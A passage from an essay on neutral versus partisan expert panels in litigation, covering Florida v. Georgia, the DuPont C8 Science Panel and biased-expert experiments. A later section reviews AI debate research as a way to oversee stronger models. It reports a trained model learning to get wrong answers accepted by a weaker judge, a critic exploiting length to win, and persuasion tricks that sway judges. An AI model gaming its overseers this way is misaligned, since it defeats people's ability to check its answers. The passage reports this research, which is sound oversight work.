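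The Court unanimously dismissed the case in April 2021. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the Court, cited evidence that Florida had allowed record oyster harvests shortly before the collapse and had put too few shells back on the beds for young oysters to grow on. Scientists were still debating what had caused the collapse, she wrote, and "we lack the expertise to settle that debate". The justices only had to decide whether it was highly probable that Georgia's water use had played more than a trivial part.

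The dismissal bound Florida but did not settle the science. Under such a high standard, the side with the burden of proof will usually lose if two plausible models conflict. If the Eighth Circuit had applied that standard in 1975, Reserve could have kept dumping in the lake.

The two masters also disagreed about the facts, which is more troubling. From the same documents and testimony, Lancaster thought Georgia was probably misusing water at Florida's expense, while the other master thought Georgia was behaving reasonably. Lancaster did not need to decide this point, so he may have examined it less closely. Still, two fact-finders rarely judge the same technical record separately, and these two agreed on who should lose but not on what had happened. Neither commissioned new research that might have shown which model was better.

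### A panel that both sides chose

DuPont began using a chemical called C8, or PFOA, in the 1950s to make Teflon at its Washington Works plant in Parkersburg, West Virginia. C8 persists in the environment and the human body. The company learned in the 1960s that C8 was toxic to animals and was reaching local groundwater, and by the late 1980s it privately considered C8 a possible human carcinogen. Even so, it increased its discharges between 1984 and 2000. This history comes from an appeals court opinion, *Travis Abbott v. E. I. du Pont de Nemours & Co* (Stranch, 2022).

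Residents sued in 2001 on behalf of everyone whose drinking water DuPont had contaminated, a class of nearly 80,000 people. They wanted medical monitoring, which means regular tests to catch any disease early. A jury would have had to decide whether C8 makes people ill when few scientists had studied its effects on humans. Instead, mediation in Boston produced an agreement in September 2004, and the court approved the final version the following February, according to Hill Peterson Carper Bee & Deitzler's *Class Action Settlement Documents*, a guide by one of the residents' law firms. Its main terms were these:

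1. The two sides would jointly choose three independent epidemiologists, called the C8 Science Panel.
2. For each disease it studied, the panel would report either a "probable link" to C8 or "no probable link".
3. Until then, class members could not sue DuPont for injuries from C8, and the legal deadlines for suing would stop running.
4. If the panel found a link, DuPont would not contest general causation for that disease in any class member's lawsuit. It would still be free to argue that something else had made that particular person ill. It would also pay up to $235 million for medical monitoring.
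5. If the panel found no link, class members would permanently lose the right to sue over that disease.

The two sides chose Tony Fletcher of the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, David Savitz of the Mount Sinai School of Medicine, and Kyle Steenland of Emory University.

Both sides had reasons to sign. The Southern District of Ohio's *Evidentiary Motions Order No. 9* (2016) explains that DuPont got seven years without injury lawsuits and the chance to eliminate tens of thousands of them permanently. The residents no longer had to prove in each case that C8 can cause a disease. Mazur had found that the winning side avoids such procedures, but in 2004 neither DuPont nor the residents could be sure who was winning.

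The agreement also let residents get cleaner water before the research was finished. DuPont had to pay for treatment systems that would cut the C8 in local supplies to "the lowest practicable levels". This made a long study easier to defend, because any harm would grow more slowly while the panel worked.

### Making the evidence

The company Brookmar collected the basic data in a $70 million survey of the residents' health. About 69,000 people gave blood and answered questions between August 2005 and July 2006. The class had voted to make each member's cash payment conditional on a medical examination, which must have helped with recruitment. DuPont also paid more than $20 million for the panel's own research.

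Blood tests in the six affected water districts showed an average of 32.91 nanograms of C8 per millilitre. *Pregnancy-Induced Hypertension “Probably Linked” to PFOA Contamination* (Holtcamp, 2012) compares this with a national average of 5.2. Savitz told Holtcamp that the panel had planned to combine the survey data with a review of the literature, but there were so few studies of people that the panel members had to do their own. In November 2006 they were planning at least nine, on subjects from heart disease and cancer to birth outcomes (Insurance Journal, 2006). They also used the new water filters as a kind of experiment, since C8 levels in people's blood fell once the filters were working. People whose levels fell also had a significant fall in LDL, the "bad" cholesterol.

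The panel asked to study nearly 5,000 employees of the plant, who were likely to have had the heaviest exposure. DuPont resisted and submitted its own study, but the panel said it would prefer one without a conflict of interest, according to West Virginia Record's *C8 science panel requests DuPont worker study*. The residents' lawyers asked the court to enforce the agreement. One of them, Harry Deitzler, recalled in West Virginia Record's *Settlement terms argued in DuPont case* that Judge Arthur Gustke said the panel would get the information if it wanted it. The panel eventually published research on the workers. Without a judge's backing, it might have had to rely on DuPont's study.

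The residents' lawyers had also insisted that the panel be free to use unpublished evidence. DuPont had given them more than a million pages of documents during the lawsuit. In Bilott (2005), a letter to the panel, their lawyer Robert Bilott said these revealed decades of internal studies of workers' liver enzymes, heart attacks, cancers and birth defects. He argued that the published studies contained only what their authors had chosen to submit. The C8 Science Panel gave more weight to transparency than Bilott had asked it to, and said in its reports that it had drawn on openly published work by other investigators so that outsiders could see the evidence behind its conclusions.

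The process was slow. In May 2011, more than six years after the court had approved the agreement, Judge Beane asked at a hearing why the panel could not finish sooner (Lyons, 2011). The panel issued its first findings that December and its last on 29 October 2012. People who already had cancer when the panel started had to wait for its findings before they could sue.

### What counts as a probable link?

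The agreement defined a probable link to mean that "it is more likely than not that there is a link" between C8 and a disease among class members, given the weight of the scientific evidence. In January 2010 the panel members were still unsure how to apply this definition, and Fletcher emailed both sides to ask for guidance.

Bilott had been arguing since 2005 for a low threshold. In his reply, Bilott (2010) told the panel members that they were standing in for a judge and jury, not doing an ordinary academic project. He said they should find a link if the evidence favored one "even in the slightest degree", by 50.1% to 49.9%. The phrase "probable link" came from *Bower v. Westinghouse*, a 1999 case in which West Virginia's highest court set out what people must prove to get medical monitoring. Lawyers widely took the phrase to mean something weaker than proof of causation. Bilott wrote that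 scientists often want confidence of 90% or more before they say that one thing causes another, and he told the panel not to apply that standard.

He was right that the parties had agreed on a lower standard than most scientists use, but 95% and 50.1% measure different things. The 95% refers to how rarely chance alone would produce such a result, while the 50.1% refers to how likely C8 is to cause the disease. Even when a study fails the 95% test, a link can be more likely than not if animal experiments and other studies support it. A study can also pass by luck. The panel looked at about 50 diseases, so if C8 were harmless and the panel ran one test for each, two or three would probably pass.

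The panel therefore had to weigh the evidence rather than simply replace one percentage with another. It considered how strong and consistent the reported associations were, whether disease became more common at higher doses, whether chance or bias could explain the pattern, and whether animal experiments made an effect plausible. Its conclusion about each disease was still a judgment, but readers could see how the panel had reached it.

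The C8 standard was also easier to meet than the doubled risk that the Oregon judge required in the breast implant cases, because the C8 agreement set no minimum size for the effect. A chemical that raised a risk by 20% could count as linked if the evidence was good enough.

### Six diseases linked and more than 40 not

The panel found a probable link to six conditions:

- kidney cancer
- testicular cancer
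- thyroid disease
- ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease
- high cholesterol
- high blood pressure in pregnancy, including pre-eclampsia

The C8 Science Panel found no probable link for more than 40 other conditions (the appeal court in the Abbott case puts the number at about 50). These included birth defects, miscarriage, stillbirth, premature or underweight babies, rheumatoid arthritis, lupus, type 1 diabetes, Crohn's disease and multiple sclerosis.

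The panel's handling of high blood pressure in pregnancy shows how it used its standard. Savitz described several studies that each had limitations and "pointed variably and modestly" towards an association, and said that taken together "there really is a signal there". That is a fair description of something more likely than not, though many scientists would hesitate to call it proof.

The C8 Science Panel based this finding on four studies, three of them its own. Its members were therefore judging their own work, which the breast implant scientists never had to do. Outsiders had some means of checking that work, because the panel published its studies in journals and other researchers could apply to the court for access to the survey data.

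"No probable link" is harder to interpret. Fletcher told Holtcamp that it could mean either clear evidence of no effect or a study too small to detect one. Suppose 10 people in the group would normally get a certain disease, and C8 raises the risk by half, so that 15 get it. Chance alone would produce 15 or more cases about 8% of the time, so the panel would struggle to tell the effect of C8 from chance. If the normal number were 1,000, a 50% increase would be obvious. Under the agreement, however, people with a rare disease lost their claims in either case. Stranch notes that the bar on suing applied even if scientists later discovered a link. Kantrowitz's judges would have had a third option, to say that the evidence allowed no finding.

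The residents' own lawyers blurred these distinctions. West Virginia Record's *Science Panel releases final C8 exposure reports, adds new disease to list* quotes Deitzler as saying in October 2012 that the reports "leave no doubt" that C8 had caused serious disease. Two years earlier, Bilott had told the panel that it needed to be barely more than half sure. The law firm Hill Peterson Carper Bee & Deitzler makes the opposite error on its web page *The C8 Science Panel*, which says that the panel "definitively excluded" a link with every other human disease.

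Later reviews have mostly supported the six links. In 2022 the US National Academies reviewed the health effects of PFAS, the family of chemicals that includes C8. They found sufficient evidence of an association with high cholesterol and kidney cancer, and limited evidence for the other four. In 2023 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified C8 as carcinogenic to humans, though mainly based on animal and laboratory evidence. Both reviews drew on the panel's research, so they were not fully independent checks.

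The National Academies also found sufficient evidence that PFAS exposure is associated with reduced growth before and after birth. This outcome is similar enough to premature birth and low birth weight to show the danger of treating "no probable link" as permanent, though it is not the same, and the review covered other chemicals besides C8. If scientists eventually conclude that C8 does cause low birth weight, their conclusion will come too late to help the families in the class.

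### What DuPont had promised not to dispute

About 3,500 class members with one of the six diseases sued DuPont, and a federal court in Ohio handled the cases together. Under the agreement, they did not have to prove that C8 can cause their disease, but each still had to prove that it had caused their own case and that DuPont was legally at fault. The judge, Edmund Sargus, approved six cases for early trials, three picked by each side, to help everyone estimate what the rest were worth.

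DuPont then tried to narrow its promise (Sargus, 2015, *In re E. I. Du Pont De Nemours & Co*). The company accepted that C8 can cause kidney cancer, but its experts wanted to testify that the first plaintiff, Carla Bartlett, had taken in too little to cause hers. They pointed out that the panel's own data showed no statistically significant link among the people with the lowest exposure. DuPont said this was an argument about one woman's illness, which the agreement allowed, but the judge held that it was an attack on general causation, which the agreement did not allow. The class included anyone who had drunk water containing at least 0.05 parts per billion of C8 for a year. The judge ruled that the panel's findings covered everyone in the class, so DuPont could not use details from the panel's reports to avoid its conclusions.

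DuPont's argument was reasonable as toxicology, since a chemical that is dangerous at a high dose may be harmless at a low one, and exposures in the class varied enormously. One later plaintiff, Kenneth Vigneron, had spent more than 20 years drinking water with 20 to 116 times the minimum level. But the agreement was equally crude in DuPont's favour, because a resident with a huge exposure and an unlinked disease could not sue, however strong the case. Letting DuPont reopen the findings for people with low doses would have released the company from its side of the agreement after the residents had kept theirs.

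The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued in its *Amicus Brief, Bartlett v. E.I. Du Pont De Nemours and Company* that the judge had taken away a defence DuPont had bargained for, and that this would discourage other companies from trying such an innovative approach. Companies may indeed be more cautious after DuPont's experience. The simplest precaution would be to say in the agreement whether a finding applies at every dose.

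The juries reached these verdicts:

| Plaintiff | Disease | Who picked the case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla Bartlett | kidney cancer | DuPont | $1.6 million |
| David Freeman | testicular cancer | plaintiffs | $5.1 million, plus $500,000 in punitive damages |
| Kenneth Vigneron | testicular cancer | plaintiffs | $2 million in compensation |
| Travis and Julie Abbott | testicular cancer (Travis) | not an early test case | $40 million for him; $10 million for her, which the judge cut to $250,000 |
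| Mrs Swartz and her husband | kidney cancer (Mrs Swartz) | not an early test case | no agreed verdict |

The same jury heard the Abbott and Swartz cases in early 2020. It failed to agree on the Swartzes' claims, which suggests that the panel's findings did not decide everything in advance.

DuPont appealed in the Bartlett case, but dropped the appeal when it settled the remaining claims in February 2017. It paid $670.7 million for just over 3,500 of them, an average of about $190,000 each, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Dupont case*. The company acted on the panel's findings only after it had lost three trials, sixteen years after the residents first sued.

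The Abbotts filed their case after the settlement. This time Judge Sargus went further and ruled that, because three juries had already found DuPont negligent, the company could no longer dispute that it had owed residents a duty of care, that it had breached that duty, or that the harm was foreseeable. The appeal court upheld the verdict two to one, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in November 2023. Thomas (2023), in *E. I. du Pont de Nemours & Co. v. Abbott*, thought the Court should have heard it. He objected that the trial court had originally described the early trials as a way of gathering information, and that they were not typical. Two of the early plaintiffs drank from wells less than a third of a mile from the plant, whereas the Abbotts' water came from wells 14 to 56 miles away.

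Neither Justice Thomas nor the dissenting appeal judge, Alice Batchelder, objected to the rule that stopped DuPont from disputing general causation. Batchelder also joined the part of the ruling that upheld the limits on DuPont's evidence about dose. Those limits came from an agreement the company had signed, but DuPont had never agreed that the first three juries would decide part of every later case.

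## Do neutral experts serve a judge better than opposing ones?

The C8 Science Panel answered to neither side, whereas Florida and Georgia each paid experts to model the same rivers. Nobody can rerun those cases with the procedures swapped, but researchers have compared the two approaches in other ways. Psychologists have staged mock cases since the early 1970s, economists have worked out when rival advocates should, in theory, reveal the truth, and computer scientists have had AI models argue before judges who know less than the models do.

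In an inquisitorial procedure, unlike an adversarial one, the judge or somebody working for the judge gathers and presents most of the evidence.

### What advocates do to the evidence

John Thibaut, a psychologist, and Laurens Walker, a law professor, ran the best-known mock cases at the University of North Carolina. *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) describes one about a bar fight, in which 104 first-year law students acted as lawyers. One man had knocked another to the floor, and the man on the floor had stabbed him with a piece of glass. The question was whether the stabbing was self-defence.

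The students bought facts about the fight at a price that rose with each purchase. Half the students represented a client and expected to earn more if that client won. The others had to help the judge reach a fair decision and had no stake in the result. The experimenters controlled how many of the facts favoured each side.

Having a client made students search harder only when the evidence looked bad. If three-quarters of the facts went against them, partisans bought about 26 facts on average, and neutral students in the same position bought about 20. Otherwise there was no significant difference. But partisans told the judge almost nothing that hurt their client, while neutral students passed on roughly the mix they had found. The table shows how this changed the share of facts favouring one party, A, by the time they reached the judge:

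| Share of the facts found that favoured A | Two neutral lawyers | A partisan on each side | A partisan for A and a neutral lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 25% | 36% | 33% |
| 50% | about 50% | about 50% | 60% |
| 75% | about 75% | 64% | 88% |

(In the columns for two neutral lawyers and two partisans, the last row is the first one seen from the other side.)

Two partisans made the weaker case look stronger than the evidence they had found justified. This helps the judge if the first evidence to turn up is unrepresentative, because neutral lawyers pass the skew on. The same effect misleads the judge if the evidence is representative. The last column gives a reason not to pit a neutral expert against a committed advocate, since the partisan gained 8 to 13 percentage points whatever the facts were. A company that argues its own case to an independent reviewer, with nobody arguing the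 other side, has much the same advantage.

The extra searching didn't give the judge more facts, because 18 to 20 different facts reached the judge under every arrangement. Lawyers may not do this extra searching in real life either. Diamond and Zeisel, who reviewed Thibaut and Walker's 1975 book *Procedural Justice*, pointed out that each student had only one case. A busy lawyer might put less effort into a weak case and more into one that looks winnable.

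A 1972 experiment tested whether advocates protect a defendant from a prejudiced judge. Students acting as judges heard 50 statements about a similar fight, 25 for each side. The experimenters had led half of them to expect guilt. Some judges heard all 50 statements from one person, and others heard 25 from a "prosecutor" and 25 from a "defence" lawyer. The prejudiced judges found the defendant guilty more often when one person presented everything, but the format made little difference to the unprejudiced judges' decisions. Diamond and Zeisel suggest that listeners discount what partisans say but are less critical of a source they think is balanced.

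Damaska, in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (1975), objected that this experiment did not measure accuracy. The judges took all 50 statements as true, so they had no witnesses to assess, and the case had no correct verdict. The prejudiced judges who found the defendant guilty might have been right. The fact-buying experiment has the same limitation, because it measured what reached the judge, not whether the judge decided correctly.

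Thibaut and Walker's results on fairness are clearer. Students in the United States, England, France and Germany all preferred the adversarial procedure, and American students did so even when they didn't know which side they would be on. That is an advantage if people more readily accept a defeat they think was fair. But Diamond and Zeisel complained that the inquisitorial procedure in the experiments was sometimes a parody of European courts, where each side also has a lawyer. Thibaut and Walker later limited their recommendation of adversarial procedures to disputes about who should get what. In *A Theory of Procedure* (1978), they argued that a disinterested third party should control the inquiry when the aim was to find out a scientific truth.

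### Hired experts and blinded ones

Expert witnesses on opposing sides often disagree, but court records cannot show whether being hired changed their opinions. *Predicting Sexual Crime*, from the Association for Psychological Science, explains that lawyers look for experts who already lean their way. The two sides would therefore disagree even if every expert were honest and immune to pressure.

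To separate the two effects, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess offenders, and misled some into thinking they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. According to Big Think, they all scored the same four files on a psychopathy checklist and on Static-99R, which predicts whether sex offenders will reoffend.

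The experts who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought the defence had. The largest gap was 0.85 standard deviations, which means a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, instead of half. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* notes that scores of 30 or more on the psychopathy checklist usually count as dangerous, so a difference of six points can matter. The experts did not recognise the problem in themselves even after seeing how their scores compared. Public employees thought private practitioners would be biased, and older experts blamed younger ones.

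These experts had met the client only briefly and used standard scoring rules. An expert who spends months with a legal team and judges messier evidence could become more biased, though the experiment did not test this. Cross-examination is more likely to expose a bias the expert knows about than one the expert sincerely denies.

One remedy is to hide the client's identity from the expert. Under a proposal by the law professor Christopher Robertson, a litigant asks an intermediary to choose a qualified expert, who reviews the case without knowing which side is asking. Unlike an appointment under Rule 706, this does not need a judge to start the process. Robertson and Yokum (2012), in *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*, showed 275 mock jurors a video of a staged medical malpractice trial with one medical expert on each side. In some versions one expert was blinded, and in the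 rest neither was. A blinded expert roughly doubled the odds of a verdict for the side that called the expert.

Later experiments found a less consistent effect. *Mock Juror and Jury Assessment of Blinded Expert Witnesses* reports that juries discussing a civil case found blinded experts more credible. In a criminal case, a blinded expert helped the defence but not the prosecution.

All this shows that jurors trust blinded experts, but it doesn't show that blinded experts are right more often. A litigant could exploit that trust by commissioning several blinded reports and showing the court only the most favorable one. If 5% of experts would support a claim, a litigant who quietly asks 14 of them has a better than even chance of finding at least one supporter. To prevent this, the intermediary would have to tell the court how many experts it had asked.

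### Why rivals might reveal more

Economists have a theoretical argument for advocates that does not require anyone to be fair-minded. Milgrom and Roberts, in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), considered people who want to influence a decision and can hide evidence but cannot fake it. Suppose a developer has run ten safety tests. A judge who knows the number of tests and what the developer wants can assume that any missing result is a bad one. Hiding a mediocre result would then make the developer look worse than showing it, so the developer shows everything, even without an opponent.

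The argument fails if the judge does not know how many tests there were. The developer can show eight good results and keep quiet about the other two. A rival who also has all ten results would produce the two bad ones, so the judge would not need to know anything in advance. Gentzkow and Kamenica state the general condition that, whatever the truth is, someone with the evidence must want it known.

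Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, asked who would bother to look for evidence. Invented numbers can illustrate the core of their argument. Suppose a search for evidence on one side has a 40% chance of finding something strong, strong evidence on both sides cancels out, and investigators earn a fee only if the evidence changes the decision.

- A neutral investigator who searches one side has a 40% chance of the fee. Searching both sides raises this only to 48%, because a second success would cancel the first. The fee must be at least 12.5 times the cost of a search to make the second search worthwhile.
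- If two advocates each search their own side, each has a 24% chance of winning. A fee of about 4.2 times the cost is enough.

On average, the neutral investigator would cost three times as much as the two advocates for the same two searches. If each search had a 50% chance of success, no fee would be high enough to get the neutral investigator to search both sides, because the second search would not raise the investigator's chance of being paid.

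This argument works only if the investigator's pay depends on the decision. The scientists on the breast implant and C8 panels did not earn more for one answer than another, so they had no financial reason to stop after finding evidence on one side. The argument applies better to an investigator whose career depends on visible results, such as an evaluator who gets attention for finding a danger but little for showing that a fear was groundless.

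### When only one side has the data

The case for opposing experts is weakest when one side holds the evidence. A critic of an AI company cannot produce a test result that only the company has seen, however well the critic is paid. In the C8 case, the residents' lawyers could challenge DuPont's published studies partly because the lawsuit had given them the company's internal documents. Both opposing and neutral experts therefore need access to the evidence before they can dispute or assess a company's claims.

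Money causes a similar problem. Demougin and Deffains conclude in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* that adversarial procedure is cheaper for any given quality of justice, but that each side's wealth limits how much it can investigate. This limit alone may make a public investigator the better choice.

Exaggeration can also mislead a judge who cannot tell which expert is right. In a model by Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016), each side chooses how far to stretch its interpretation of the evidence. A more extreme interpretation is less likely to win but brings a larger gain if it does. The resulting decisions favour the side with the less likely and more extreme interpretation, which resembles what happened to the underdog in the law students' case. A neutral investigator avoids this bias but knows less than the parties. *Evidence Production in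 Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares a court that hears each side's best evidence with one that hears an average sample, and finds that neither is always better.

### AI models that argue before a judge

AI safety researchers study this question because people will have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two such systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. The proposal led to experiments that, unlike the 1970s studies, used questions with a known right answer.

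Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI model argues for an answer that is right half the time. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. The same year, Kenton and colleagues found weaker and less consistent gains when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

Later work has mostly favoured debate for human judges. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical, to judge factual claims about the disease. The advocates were copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a session with a single consultant. When judges started with the right answer and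 the consultant argued for the wrong one, half of them changed their minds.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and little-known scientific topics. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy. Debate probably helped less than the rise suggests, because the debate group began well below the 50% expected from guessing and some improvement was likely anyway. The nine-point gap between the final scores could also easily be chance in groups of fewer than 100 people. However, another group in the study went from 52.0% to 63.0% after a debate, which makes a real benefit more plausible.

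Debate helped AI judges less reliably. Carro and colleagues found that it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a difference that was not quite statistically significant.

A consultant is an advocate without an opponent, so none of this shows that opposing experts serve a judge better than a neutral one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) provides a better test of neutrality. One AI model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, and a critic could agree or disagree with it, which makes the critic more like an independent reviewer than a hired opponent. In three of five pairings of models, a weaker AI judge did better with the critic than when it heard only the proposer, mainly because it accepted fewer wrong answers.

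In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge checked the critic's points. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the disagreement instead of checking it. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. The result is tentative because there were only five pairings, but it suggests that one competent independent review can provide most of the benefit of a debate, at least on problems where the judge can check an answer.

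An opponent may matter more over time, as advocates learn which bad arguments a particular judge accepts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics problems by rewarding it whenever a weaker model, acting as judge, accepted its answer. The trained model soon learned to get wrong answers accepted. Adding a critic rewarded for persuading the judge to reject answers kept the judge reliable for much longer, and raised the trained model's best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. But the critic needed a word limit, because without one it wrote longer and longer criticisms, which the judge favored, and won almost every time.

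Human judges can be swayed by similar tricks. In an experiment with 369 people, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that techniques such as jargon and padding moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right. Speaking order can matter too. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that judges favoured whoever spoke second, so Carro and colleagues had both debaters present their arguments at the same time.

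### How many experts make a fair panel?

Even honest opposing experts can mislead a judge about how many of their colleagues agree with them. Suppose 95% of the specialists in a large field hold one view and 5% hold the other. One witness per side makes the field look evenly split. A neutral panel of three specialists, picked at random and deciding by majority, would almost always reach the view most of the field holds. If p is the share of specialists who hold the minority view, the chance that at least two of the three hold it is 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or about 0.7% when p = 0.05.

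The panel's advantage shrinks if the field is divided:

| How the field is split | Minority view wins on a panel of three | Minority view wins on a panel of nine |
|---|---|---|
| 95 to 5 | 0.7% | almost never |
| 60 to 40 | 35% | 27% |

When experts split 60 to 40, tripling the size of the panel barely helps, and it would take nearly 70 members to get the risk below 5%. Even unanimity offers little reassurance, because a panel of three would be unanimous 28% of the time, and almost a quarter of those unanimous panels would hold the minority view. Hearing one witness per side is also less misleading here, since an even split is close to the actual one.

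These figures assume that the members are a random sample and decide independently. Real panels are not random, because the people who choose them exclude anyone with a conflict of interest and often anyone who has taken a position. Members also influence one another. Carro and colleagues found that discussing a debate in a group after watching it did not improve people's accuracy (63.0% before, 62.2% after), while combining their separate answers by vote worked well.

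Panels of AI judges did worse when they had to reach a consensus. In panels of seven copies of the same model, judges who were right but outnumbered gave in about twice as often as judges who were wrong and outnumbered. In panels that mixed different models, the outnumbered judges who were wrong gave in more often. Going from three judges to seven did not significantly improve accuracy. Human experts are less alike than copies of one model, but those who trained in the same places and read the same journals may share mistakes too. This supports the Oregon judge's decision to make his advisers write separately.

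The calculation also assumes that the majority view is the best available guide, but majorities are sometimes wrong. A panel can correct for this if its members examine the evidence instead of reporting what they already think, but two small panels drawn from a divided field may still reach different answers. Both sides will know this, so they will fight over who gets appointed.

When specialists are divided, then, a judge learns more from a panel that describes the disagreement, as Judge Pointer asked his to do, than from one that votes on it. A small neutral panel is most useful when specialists largely agree but the contest in court hides their agreement, as with breast implants in 1998. If specialists are split, as informed people are about how dangerous future AI will be, new evidence is more likely to settle the question than another panel's opinion.

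## Which design features went with credible rulings?

The earlier cases produced nine rulings or recommendations, from seven disputes, that can be compared on the four tests of credibility. Kantrowitz's science court has no row in the table because it never heard a real dispute.

| Who judged | Did the deciding authority adopt it? | Did it survive review? | Did later evidence agree? | Did the losing side act on it? |
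|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve Mining courts and their experts, 1974–75 | Yes | Yes, without the immediate shutdown | Unclear | Yes, slowly |
| Aspartame board, 1980 | On brain damage but not on tumours | Not on tumours | Unclear | Searle did not have to |
| Oregon implant advisers, 1996 | Mostly | No appeal | Yes | The cases settled |
| National implant panel, 1998 | Other judges relied on it | No appeal | Yes | Yes, in settlements |
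| Laptop patent master, 2008 | Yes | Yes, but not all his reasoning | No such test exists | Unknown |
| C8 Science Panel, 2011–12 | Yes, by contract | Yes | Mostly | Yes, after three trials |
| First Florida–Georgia master, 2017 | No | – | Unclear | – |
| Second Florida–Georgia master, 2019 | Yes | No higher court | Unclear | Yes, the claim ended |
| Ford patent master, before 2020 | Not on the disputed term | – | No such test exists | – |

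Only the C8 panel passes all four tests, and only on a generous reading. Later evidence is fairly clear for just three of the nine, and it supported all three. At best, the comparison shows which features went with rulings that other people adopted, upheld and obeyed. It can't show which features make a ruling accurate, because none of the nine has clearly turned out to be wrong.

The cases are also few, and they are not a random sample. Eight features that can each be present or absent give 256 combinations, so seven disputes would fit many different theories. Researchers also tend to write about large or bitter disputes rather than ones that a court-appointed expert settles quickly, which leave little to study.

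### The question

Rulings held up both with and without a narrow question fixed in advance. Two of the most successful panels had such a question in writing before they started work. The C8 agreement defined what the scientists had to decide about each disease, and Judge Pointer's order did the same for implants. The Oregon advisers got their questions only after the hearing, and their findings also held up. In the Reserve Mining case, the main issue changed from water pollution to cancer a year into the lawsuit, yet the clean-up order survived. The aspartame board had fixed questions, but the FDA commissioner reversed its answer on tumours.

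Narrow questions may be associated with good results only because they are easier to answer. They can also prevent a hearing, as in Minnesota, where the farmers refused one limited to health and safety.

### The people who judge

DuPont and the residents chose the C8 panel together, which made it hard for either to call the panel biased later. There is little other evidence that joint selection matters. Neither side chose the national implant panel, yet later reviews agreed with its findings. All the participants in the aspartame case nominated candidates for the board, but its ruling still did not stand. DuPont did not accept losing gracefully, even though it had helped choose the C8 panel. The two sides may have reached their agreement more because of its timing, since neither yet knew who was winning.

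Screening for conflicts of interest is better supported, though mainly as a defence against attack. Hooper and colleagues report that the six people who selected the national implant panel sold their own and their families' shares in about 20 companies involved in the litigation, paid the capital gains tax, and spent more than 100 hours searching databases for candidates' connections. Even so, small payments from manufacturers to one panel member gave the plaintiffs grounds for attack. Neither those payments nor the Oregon judge's use of his cousin seems to have changed any findings.

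The selectors had to decide what counted as a prior commitment. The immunologist Betty Diamond had recently helped the American College of Rheumatology review its statement that implants posed no demonstrable extra risk. Her committee wanted to add that more information could be expected on "non-traditional diseases", but the College declined. The selectors accepted her because her committee's position was neutral and wait-and-see. A rule against anyone who had worked on an official statement would have needlessly excluded her.

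### The evidence

The power to produce data made the biggest difference where little research existed. Without the residents' health survey and its own studies, the C8 panel could have said little about most diseases. Neither special master in the Florida–Georgia case commissioned research, and scientists were still arguing about the oysters when the case ended. But the implant panels managed well without doing experiments, because others had already done the studies. Producing data also takes a lot of money and time, and many procedures would look good with the C8 panel's budget and seven years to work.

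Questioning by the parties revealed the implant panelist's payments but did not change any of the panel's scientific findings. The judge's questions did more in the Ford case, where they exposed the weakness of Versata's argument. The aspartame board's public hearing did not catch the mistaken hamburger figure. DuPont could not dispute the C8 panel's findings in front of juries, and those findings have mostly held up. Journal reviewers had examined the panel's studies by then, and their review may have partly substituted for a challenge in court.

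### The answer

Nearly every judge, panel and master in the table gave written reasons, so there are few rulings without reasons to compare. Reasons can make a ruling easier to overturn. The FDA commissioner could attack the aspartame board's tumour finding because the board had stated the background rate it used. That counts against the ruling on the second test, but it also allows errors to be corrected. Separate opinions had a clearer benefit in Oregon, where they showed that the advisers disagreed.

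Stating a standard of proof did not always prevent confusion. The C8 panel still had to ask what its written definition of "probable link" meant, and the FDA commissioner's advisers split over whether Searle had met the legal standard for aspartame. But Florida's defeat under a strict standard suggests that how strict the standard is matters a great deal.

The last feature is a decision-maker who has to act on the findings or respond to them. The university science courts had no such person, and they changed no policy. DuPont was bound by contract, and a judge who uses a special master must rule on every objection. The national implant panel bound nobody, but its report soon became useful because judges across the country had to decide whether to admit testimony about systemic disease. The aspartame case shows the limit of this feature, since the commissioner had to respond to the board but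 was free to disagree. Money may explain part of the pattern, because there was usually a lot at stake where somebody had to decide, and the parties might have taken any competent report seriously.

On this record, three features have the best support: somebody must respond to the findings, the judges must have enough evidence or be able to produce it, and they must have no ties that the losing side can attack. If this list is right, a panel that lacks any of them should run into trouble. The three cases below played no part in making the list, but their outcomes were already known, so a case that fits the list is weaker evidence for it than a case that doesn't fit is against it.

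### A climate panel chosen by one side

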